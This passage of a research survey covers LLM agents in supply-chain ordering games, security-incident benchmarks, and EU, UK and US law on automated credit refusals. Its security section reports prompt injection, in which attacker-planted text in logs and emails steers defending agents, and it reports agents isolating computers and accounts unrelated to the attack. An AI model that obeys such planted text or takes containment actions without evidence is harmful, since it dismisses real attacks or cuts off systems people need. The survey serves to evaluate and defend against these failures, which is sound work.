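Only six student teams provide a usable comparison over 25 weeks. Four spent less than GPT-5 mini's average, and the other two spent $11,840 and $14,755, far more than the agents spent in any run. The students' results came from different groups of people, whereas GPT-5 mini's cheap and expensive runs had the same instructions and the same customers. A company can compare the records of several planners and keep the best one, but it cannot tell in advance whether its agents' next run will be good or bad.

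Consistency alone would not make an agent useful. GPT-4o mini's costs for stock and backlog varied least between runs of the 20-week game, with a standard deviation of 13% of the average, but they were among the highest of any model.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues define agent bullwhip as run-to-run variance in orders that grows from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next, even though customers buy the same amounts in every run. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares weeks within one game. Theirs compares the same week across many games:

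Ψ<sub>k</sub>(*t*) = Var<sub>r</sub>(*q*<sub>k,t</sub>) / Var<sub>r</sub>(*q*<sub>k−1,t</sub>)

Here *r* is the run. A Ψ above 1 means that firm *k*'s orders vary more between runs than its customer's do. Suppose that in week 15 of four identical games, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.5 and 8, so Ψ is 16. A similar ratio divides one firm's variance in week *t* + 1 by its variance in week *t* to show how the variance changes over time.

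With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied more between runs at firms further up the supply chain. In week 15, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in all 30 runs, while the distributor's and the factory's were widely spread. Each firm's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks passed. If a distributor orders 12 cases in one run and 16 in another, its stock will differ two or three weeks later, which may lead its agent to make a very different decision.

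Real demand also varies, so the researchers split the total variance of an order into two parts. *D* is the pattern of customer demand and ε is the randomness in the agents' decisions:

Var(*q*<sub>k,t</sub>) = Var<sub>D</sub>(E<sub>ε</sub>[*q*<sub>k,t</sub> | *D*]) + E<sub>D</sub>[Var<sub>ε</sub>(*q*<sub>k,t</sub> | *D*)]

The variance in orders has two parts, one from demand and one from the agents. Suppose demand is equally likely to be low or high, and a wholesaler orders 6 cases on average when demand is low and 10 when it is high. The variance of those two averages is 4. If the wholesaler's orders also vary between identical runs with a variance of 9, the total variance is 13. Better sales forecasts could reduce the 4 but not the 9.

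To isolate the second part, the researchers fixed demand at 4 cases a week. Orders still diverged between runs, so changes in demand could not have caused the divergence. It was again larger for firms further up the chain and in later weeks.

A simplified mathematical model shows how a small amount of randomness can grow. In it, each firm forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order and the rest to its previous forecast. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including beer on order, up to θ times that forecast. On average, each firm multiplies the variance it receives by at least:

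Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If only the retailer's decisions were random, the variance of the factory's orders would be at least 2.6³ (about 18) times that of the retailer's orders. The model allows negative orders, which no real firm could place, and Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow this rule. But the model does show that an ordinary stocking rule can magnify randomness from a single agent.

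### Why majority votes did not help

Long and colleagues also tried setting each order to the most frequent of 10 answers, and then of 100. Orders varied between runs about as much as before, and extreme ones still occurred. Using the median instead worked no better.

They conclude that the model has no stable policy for managing stock. For instance, it overreacts to backlog or ignores beer already on its way. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the answers share, as with the recurring errors on loan files.

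That explains why voting does not make the orders good, but if the model made the same mistake every time, the runs would be identical. For the runs to differ, some of the votes must be close. Suppose the model answers 8 cases 41% of the time and 20 cases 39% of the time. Even with 100 answers per vote, 20 would win about 40% of the time. One such win changes the stock figures for the following weeks, and the other firms' agents then respond to them. To make the runs consistent, voting would have to remove nearly all the randomness at every firm, because the chain magnifies whatever remains.

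### Spending limits and shared information

The simplest remedy was a hard limit on what each agent could spend. In the 20-week game, it cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The limit prevents panic buying, in which an agent that has run out of beer places a huge order that its suppliers mistake for real demand. The Qwen model rarely panic-bought in the shorter game, and the limit cut its costs by only 3%.

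The spending limit had a larger effect with Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks, where each agent could spend up to twice the total customer demand. Average costs fell by 22%, and the cost of the worst run fell by 45%.

The researchers could choose a sensible limit because they knew the demand in advance. Customers in the game buy 184 cases over 25 weeks, and the limit was twice that, or 368. If a company expected to sell 184 cases and set the same limit, but customers wanted 500, its agent would have to stop buying while the shelves were empty. A much looser limit would let more of the bad orders through.

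Sharing some kinds of information also helped. When every agent could see what customers were buying that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its swings brought GPT-4o mini's total saving to 69%, but more advanced models did worse with the history and analysis than with current sales alone. Sharing data on stock and beer in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

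Changing the instructions had less predictable effects. The researchers told the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, a more specific goal than minimising total costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%, but Long and colleagues' cost table shows increases of 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A company that copied the successful wording from one model to another could therefore raise its costs considerably.

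### Training one model for all four firms

The largest improvement came from training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with group relative policy optimisation, which compares costs across a batch of games. For example, if the wholesaler's costs from week 10 to the end are $200, $250, $300 and $450 in four games, the average is $300. Training then makes the wholesaler's week-10 orders in the first two games more likely and its order in the fourth less likely.

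The training games used random demand, while the test used the standard jump from 4 to 8 cases, so the model could not simply memorise the test. Over 30 runs, its results compare with the untrained model's as follows:

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
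| Trained on all four roles | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The trained agents never ordered 100 cases or more, even without a spending limit, and adding the limit helped only slightly. A company that cannot retrain its model, as is usual with models rented from a provider, could still get much of the reliability gain from the limit alone.

Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's experience and costs. These agents did worse than the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the lack of coordination when each firm tries to reduce only its own costs. For example, a retailer that places a huge order to avoid backlog does not pay for the surplus that its suppliers build up in response.

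The important difference seems to be that one model learned from all four positions. Scoring decisions by a firm's own costs cannot be the whole explanation, because the $952 result also came from scoring each decision that way, one of several methods tried, instead of by the chain's total costs. A model that plays only the retailer gets no training on how its erratic orders affect a factory. Each separate model also has less experience to learn from, and the other models keep changing their behaviour while it learns.

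This limits who could use the method. A company that owns its factory, warehouses and shops could combine their records to train one model, but four independent firms would have to share cost data they might prefer to keep private, since a supplier could use a customer's costs in a price negotiation.

### Other tests of the same game

Other researchers have found that language models produce the ordinary bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them amplified swings in demand. The paper reports ratios of standard deviations instead of variances, so its figures are smaller than they would be on the scale used above. In one setting, Qwen-2.5 had a ratio of 13.78, or about 190 in variances. Sharing information about the other firms reduced the 13.78 to 4.45.

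This seems to conflict with the finding that stock data often made results worse, but the models and the shared information differed between the two studies. A low ratio can also be misleading. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero when it had information about its partners, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the agents copying each other's orders.

They also tested a simpler problem, in which a seller orders once and cannot keep what is left over. If average demand is 100 but the profit on each sale is high, the best order might be 150, since running out costs more than leftover stock. People tend to order too close to the average. If μ is average demand and *q*\* the best order, the benchmark describes this with an anchoring factor α:

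*q* = μ + (1 − α)(*q*\* − μ)

GPT-4.1 had a factor of about 0.4, which would mean ordering 130. GPT-4o had a factor of 1 in one version of the task, so it ordered the average and ignored the profit margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite avoided this mistake entirely but had the strongest bullwhip effect of the five, which suggests that a model that passes a test of single orders may still manage a supply chain badly.

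In a later study of the full game, *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays only the retailer, and the other firms follow fixed equations. With DeepSeek-V3, costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 depending on how the researchers organised the agent. Letting several copies of the model discuss each order produced the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1. A good result for one arrangement is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform, even on the same task.

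*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) addresses sign-off more directly, because the agents running its four firms can ask for advice or approval. The researchers score an agent's autonomy by how many of its tasks it sets for itself and how seldom it consults anyone. Autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. Firms near the factory did better with more autonomy, while firms near the customer did worse. But the game lasts 10 weeks and a delivery takes at least four, so nothing ordered after week 6 arrives before the end. This leaves little time for the growing instability seen in the 25-week games to develop.

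Neither study repeats the 30-run comparison with a stronger model in all four roles, so it is unclear how much agent bullwhip would remain. The three models compared were small or are now dated. The gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini suggests that newer models could have considerably lower average costs, though reliability can improve at a different rate.

### How far the results apply to real firms

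Long and colleagues compared agents with students instead of experienced managers, but they cite earlier research in which students and managers had comparable results in the Beer Game. The small number of teams is probably the bigger weakness. Simulating more managers with language models would not fix this. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine published management experiments with language models in place of people. The models usually reproduced the main effect but missed the spread of human answers, including the extremes, so a simulated team would be a poor guide to how badly real teams can fail.

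The game is also much simpler than a real supply chain. It has one product, each firm has one supplier, delays are fixed, and every agent receives correct figures. The agents cannot misread a delivery email or work from a false stock count, as those in the earlier examples could. Unlike real firms, though, they cannot telephone a supplier or cancel an order.

The study's cost tables compare agents only with students and other agents, not with the formulas many firms already use to calculate orders, which may be harder to beat. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) tested a system in which a language model interpreted the problem and optimisation software calculated the order. Across 70 inventory scenarios, this system beat a language model working alone. In one case, GPT-4o correctly noted that a warehouse could hold 80 units, but recommended reordering up to 80 whenever stock fell to 89 or below.

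A stronger model can also write the formula itself. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol designed a rule for a single firm that loses a sale whenever it runs out:

order = min{*q̄*, (*T* − *m* − γ√*v*)<sup>+</sup>}

The rule starts with a target, *T*, and subtracts the stock the firm expects to have left when the order arrives, *m*. It then adjusts the result for the uncertainty in that estimate, *v*, using a factor γ that the designer sets. The <sup>+</sup> turns a negative order into zero, and *q̄* caps the order. With a target of 100, 60 units expected to remain, *v* = 16, γ = −0.5 and a cap of 50, the firm orders 100 − 60 + 2 = 42.

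The rule gives the same order for the same figures, so it removes the variance caused by an agent's changing decisions. It might not remove the ordinary bullwhip effect. In the worked example, every firm followed a fixed rule, and the factory still went from 4 cases to 68.

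## Tests of language models on security incidents

Researchers can stage a cyberattack on a test network, keep the logs, and have a language model analyze them afterwards, so its mistakes harm nobody. In most such tests, the model only reads evidence or judges an alert. In a few, it also chooses a response, and these tests come closest to measuring how often an agent would cut off the wrong computer or account.

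### Questions about evidence

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests whether models understand evidence that someone else has collected. The evidence includes records of what malicious software did in an isolated environment and reports on attackers' methods. The questions are multiple choice and can have several correct answers.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes the two scoring rules. Exact match gives credit only if the model picks every correct option and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options the model picks by the number of options that are either correct or picked. If A, B and C are correct and the model picks A, B and D, it scores zero on exact match and 2/4, or 50%, on the Jaccard score.

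The security vendor SentinelOne objects in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that real analysts also have to look for more evidence and decide when to stop. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to search for evidence. It has 7,542 questions, which agents answer by querying 57 tables of logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment. An agent might start from an alert about a finance employee's account and have to name the network address behind the login. Both tests require only answers, so a model cannot disrupt anything or lose points for doing so.

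### Searching for an attack without an alert

The lowest scores come from threat hunting, in which nobody tells the agent where to look. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses test cases built from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times and names changed. Each case is a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent must search it and report the exact time of every malicious event. The answer key comes from detection rules written in Sigma, a common format for such rules.

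The best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of malicious events. No model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

The 3.8% is a share of events, so it doesn't mean the model would notice only 3.8% of attacks. One attack can leave hundreds of malicious events in the logs. An analyst may need only a few of them to see that an intruder has taken over an account, but would need many more to be sure of finding everything the intruder changed.

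Security Today (2026) reported a much higher figure from the same benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 detecting 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. Averaging by tactic could explain much of the difference. If an attack leaves 10 events under one tactic and 900 under another, and the model finds 9 under each, it has found 18 of 910 events, or 2%, but its average per tactic is (90% + 1%) / 2, or about 46%. The two reports may also cover different versions of the test, since Security Today counts 11 models.

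The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI for security teams. In SecurityBrief, Simbian claims 95% accuracy in customers' live systems. It attributes this partly to the software it builds around the models, so it benefits if models look weak without that software.

### How a system can be 93% right and miss 40% of attacks

The high accuracy and agreement rates that vendors report are usually for alert triage, which is easier than threat hunting because an alert already points to a time, a computer and a suspicious act. Most alerts are also harmless, so a system can agree with analysts most of the time by dismissing nearly every alert.

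Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through working security-monitoring software. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding logs and either dismissed the alert or escalated it. Only 225 of the 1,247 alerts belonged to the attack, so a system that dismissed every alert would have been right 82% of the time.

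The researchers compared five ways of organising the agent. The simplest made up to three searches and then decided, and it did best overall. Its published scores imply these results:

| | Escalated | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 134 | 91 |
| Harmless | 1 | 1,021 |

Of the five designs tested, the one that missed the fewest attack alerts made the right decision on 1,155 alerts, or 93%, but still dismissed 40% of those that belonged to the attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of security agents, estimates that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those estimates are not based on the same alerts.

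Models do better when they don't have to decide what evidence to collect. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave GPT-5 the relevant network recording with each alert, and the model recognised nearly all the false alarms and most of the real attacks, though the two sets contained only 100 and 35 alerts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) compared models that saw only the alert and an overview of the data with the same models following a fixed investigation procedure. The models got every malicious case wrong without the procedure, but GPT-5-mini got them all right with it.

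### What agents did after an empty search

Tsegai and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their decisions. One design, which chose each search after seeing the result of the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agent often treated an empty result as evidence that nothing had happened, although it may only have searched the wrong hour or computer.

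Asking an agent to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. In another, it corrected 25 and reversed 132. In the first design, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence, so it was reinterpreting what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third weighs the verdict and the challenge and can order more searches. The system needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and raised about 12 false alarms.

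In this test, the third agent corrected 31 proposed verdicts and made no correct verdict wrong, although all the agents used the same model. Anthropic's AI shop manager also used the same model as the agent it supervised, but was a poor check on it. An independent view of the evidence may therefore matter more than a different model.

The improvement may be smaller on other alerts because the researchers designed the new system after studying failures on these same ones, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Three came from another kind of scan. Only two came from an attempt to gain higher privileges, which is too few to show how the system handles an intruder who is already inside.

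### Planning a repair

After an agent finds an intruder, it still has to close every route the intruder could use to return. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud computers. The models received copies of the computers' disks, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. They could read the disks but not change them, and nobody carried out the plans.

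Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten cases, and three other language models graded the reports against these checkpoints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% on average across detection and planning. In each of the ten cases, every model missed at least one problem or failed to plan a repair for it.

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, with a gap of 34.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. On average, they scored 75.4% on detecting traces of the intrusion but 58.8% on detecting how an attacker stays in the system. If a plan removes a malicious program but not the scheduled task that reinstalls it, the program will return.

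Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, measured the length of the response. They used logs from 25 published incidents and five false alarms. In their scheme, a system has recovered once six things are true:

- The attack can no longer spread.
- The responders know its extent.
- They have preserved the evidence.
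- The attacker no longer has access.
- The same attack would not work again.
- Users have their services back.

Each action counts as one step, or as two if it includes anything unnecessary. Unnecessary shutdowns therefore worsen a plan's score, but the penalty for needlessly shutting down the payroll server is the same as for a wasted log search.

Hammar and colleagues wanted fewer invented actions, meaning ones that sound plausible but bring recovery no closer. Let *J*(*s*) be the expected number of steps left when the system is in state *s*, and let *s*′ be its state after the action. An action is invented if:

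*J*(*s*) = E[*J*(*s*′)]

One method trains a small model on 68,000 incidents and gives it current information about threats. At each step, the model proposes three actions, predicts how the recovery would continue after each, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted recovery. If each proposal had an independent 20% chance of being invented, all three would be invented 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

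Invented actions became rarer as the number of proposals grew, but more slowly than calculated. The researchers attribute this to running too few simulations. The model also judges its own proposals, so the same false belief could affect both the action and the prediction.

The method needed 13.46 steps on average, 17% fewer than the 16.21 for Google's Gemini 2.5, the best of the larger models. Without the planning stage, it needed 20.87. Failed recoveries hardly differed, at 3.0% against 3.3%, so the main gain was fewer wasted steps. Unplugging a cable and rebuilding a server each count as one step, so the step count doesn't measure recovery time. Hammar and colleagues advise that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out.

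Later papers report further gains. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent with recovery times 23% shorter than those of leading general models, but lists more realistic time estimates among the improvements its evaluation still needs. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) adds an agent that turns each planned action into commands and tests the plans on a software copy of the network. The system's success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of general models.

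### Containing the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests four models that choose and execute responses during a simulated attack. The attacker steals a password through a deceptive email, moves to another computer and tries to take data. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts. The attack continues until the agent contains it.

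Each model played 40 episodes. Barnes reports a false-positive rate of 45% to 82.5%, by which he means the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, not the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. His percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Second as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
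| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of containing wrong targets across all 40 episodes, mainly because it took no containment action in 15 of them. When it acted, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to contain a wrong target. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also contained targets unrelated to the attack. Only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had looked up reliable evidence about the target.

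An agent gains one point for a correct containment and loses half a point for a wrong one, up to a cap. Ignoring a small penalty per step, containing a target raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than one in three. The agent loses nothing for letting the attacker continue. DeepSeek had the highest total score despite wrong containments in 26 episodes, and Barnes warns against using the total alone to decide whether a model is ready for use.

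The models' instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have made the models more likely to use them. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may use the tools more sparingly.

### Agents on live test networks

In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) let their system act on two running test networks, each with office computers and industrial equipment. Fixed rules respond at once to familiar signs of attack. A language model then looks for what the rules missed, using a summary of recent evidence and a record of earlier actions. Both can trigger only responses from a fixed list, such as isolating a computer or revoking a credential.

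The language model helped most when an attacker kept returning. In one of the seven attacks, the rules repeatedly ended the intruder's session, and each time the intruder logged in again with the same stolen credential. Based on the record of these failed responses, the language model restricted the credential instead. In another attack, the signs were too ambiguous for the rules, which failed to protect any of the five targets, but the system protected all five when the language model was added.

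Boboila and colleagues also tried giving models the raw logs. Even the best model was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, and precision fell to 3.8%. Chona and colleagues' earlier threat-hunting result was also 3.8%, but it measured the share of malicious events found, not precision.

The score in this test combines how far the attacker got, the damage to important systems and the disruption that the defence caused. This is fairer than ignoring disruption, but a system can make up for a needless shutdown by stopping the attacker sooner, and the combined score won't reveal that it did. The tests treat disruption in very different ways:

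| Test | What the agent could do | How scoring treats needless disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chona and colleagues | Search stored logs and flag events | None possible |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Search replayed logs, then dismiss or escalate | Counts false alarms; no disruption possible |
| Wang and colleagues | Read disk copies and write a repair plan | None possible, since nobody carries out the plan |
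| Hammar and colleagues | Write a response plan | An action with unnecessary parts counts as two steps |
| Barnes | Contain targets in a simulation | Half a point off per wrong containment, up to a cap |
| Boboila and colleagues | Act on live test networks | Forms part of a combined score |

*SIR-Bench* gives much more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms, partly because a false alarm takes up analysts' time but does no direct security harm. This weighting is reasonable if an analyst receives the alarm. But if the agent responds to a false alarm by isolating a server, everyone who uses that server loses access to it.

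Some actions are too risky for an agent even when it has identified the threat correctly. Boboila and colleagues give the example of a stolen password for the main administrator account. Services and scheduled tasks across the network may have stored that password, and resetting it could break them. Nobody can reliably list them all, so an agent can restrict the account, but a person has to plan the reset.

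### When attackers write the evidence

Attackers write some of the data that a defending agent reads. Logs record what outsiders send to a company's systems, and an agent investigating a deceptive email reads the email itself. A language model receives this material as text, along with its instructions, and may mistake the attacker's text for instructions. It could then dismiss a real attack or isolate a computer that the company needs.

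*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text planted in logs could manipulate GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. With no defence, the manipulation succeeded 26.6% of the time, averaged over several kinds of planted text and three tasks. The strongest defence, which told the model to treat log contents as untrusted data and limited its output to set forms, reduced the average to 11.8%. Restricting the output cannot solve the whole problem, because the planted text may still affect which of the permitted answers the model chooses.

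Unlike the model in that test, which could only label, summarise and recommend, Barnes's four agents could act. Each sometimes took an action that used details from planted text. With the most effective kind of text, this happened in up to 25% of episodes. Barnes did not test a defence.

### Wrongful containment on an ordinary day

Barnes's results come closest to a rate of wrongful containment, but every episode contained a real attack. Most employees go months without an intruder in their account, and the tests with live or simulated containment do not measure how often an agent would lock them out during that time. As the earlier calculation showed, even a very low false-positive rate on harmless events can produce more wrong lockouts than right ones.

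These tests also use general models and research prototypes. A commercial product may add strict confidence thresholds, as Microsoft's does, or knowledge of the customer's network, so it could make far fewer mistakes. Outside testers would need many more cases than these experiments have to check a claim such as Microsoft's 99%. A product that was right 99% of the time would have about a two-thirds chance of making no mistakes in 40 containments, but many worse products could also make none. Testers would need about 300 containments without a mistake to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, and someone would have to investigate independently whether each one was justified.

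## Who answers in law for an agent's decision

No major legal system treats an AI agent as a person who can owe money or an explanation, so a human or an organisation has to answer for the agent's decisions. Data protection and credit law protect loan applicants, and contract law governs automated orders. A company whose security software shuts down the wrong server must mostly rely on its agreement with the vendor. Courts and lawmakers developed most of these rules for scoring models and simple trading programs, so it is often unclear how the rules apply to language models.

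### Europe's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The CJEU (2023) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender may decide automatically only in one of three situations:

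- The decision is necessary for a contract between the lender and the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The applicant has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The agent can therefore refuse a loan without human review, but the applicant can have a person review the refusal afterwards.

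A lender refused a loan to OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

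If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The CJEU prevented this by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

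Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit reference agency, not just the lender. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national statute authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not itself rule that SCHUFA had broken the law. The German court had serious doubts that the statute did so, because it regulates how companies use scores, not how they create them.

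Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The word "solely" had worried lawyers for years, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If a bank employee signs every refusal but departs from a credit agency's score in only 1 case in 200, the agency has probably still made an automated decision, because its score largely determines the outcome. It is less clear how the CJEU's ruling applies when a lender uses its own model. A token signature would not take the lender outside Article 22, however, because guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

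### What a refused applicant can demand

A later case concerned what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

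In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the applicant can tell which of her data it used and how. It has this duty even if the system is complicated. A formula or a description of every step would not be an adequate explanation, because it would be too hard to understand. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

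An explanation of that kind would have exposed the missed payslip. The lender could write that it had recorded a monthly income of £1,400 and estimated an 11% risk of default. It could add that with an income of £2,400 it would have estimated the risk at 5% and approved the application. The applicant would see at once that one of her jobs was missing. She has a separate right to a copy of her data and can have errors corrected.

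The word "actually" matters for language models because the reason an agent gives for refusing a loan may not be what caused the refusal. A lender that passes that reason on to the applicant may not have explained the procedure it actually applied.

A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret, but it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case and decides what the company has to disclose. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

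None of this entitles the applicant to a loan, since a person at the lender can review her case and refuse her again. She gets the explanation only if she asks for it.

### Fines in Hamburg and Berlin

HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection regulator, reports a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company's system had automatically refused several customers' credit card applications even though they had good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them enough information. The regulator reduced the fine because the company cooperated and put considerable effort into improving its process, and the company accepted it.

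Berlin's regulator had imposed a similar fine two years earlier, ordering a bank to pay €300,000 for not being transparent about the automated refusal of a credit card application (BlnBDI, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023).

Both regulators punished companies for failing to explain a refusal, not for the refusal. A missing explanation is easier to prove than a wrong refusal, because the regulator can read the company's reply without working out whether the customer would have repaid. But a lender that clearly explains a poor decision may avoid a fine, and any fine goes to the state rather than to the applicants.

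### Britain's looser rule and the EU AI Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that generally permit such decisions if safeguards are in place. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

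A British lender therefore no longer has to fit each automatic refusal into one of the three exceptions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, produced the result. An employee signing whatever the score suggests might not count as meaningful involvement.

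The EU's AI Act adds duties for lenders, although the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act classifies most systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer of such a system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it.

The lender will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It will also have to keep logs and, before it starts using the system, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) points out that both the GDPR and the AI Act matter to companies that use AI in decisions. The Hamburg fine was based on the GDPR, so the postponement would not have helped that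 company.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has no general ban on automated lending, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the rule, which America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes, a lender that refuses an applicant must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. If she does, the lender has 30 days to reply.

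Under the federal regulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender must give an applicant the principal reasons for its decision, such as her income or a past bankruptcy. It cannot simply tell her that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

Many lenders choose their reasons for denying credit from a sample checklist. In a circular on AI, the CFPB (2023) considered whether they may do so when none of the listed reasons accurately describes why the model refused someone. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports that in many circumstances they may not, because the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. That duty is in the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular.

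An American applicant does not have to know that a computer decided, since the duty to give reasons also covers refusals by people. But she may learn less than a European applicant. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the missed payslip case, the notice might give her income as the reason without mentioning the figure of £1,400. That would give her a clue to the mistake, but she would have to ask further questions to find it. ECOA also gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

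### Disparate impact

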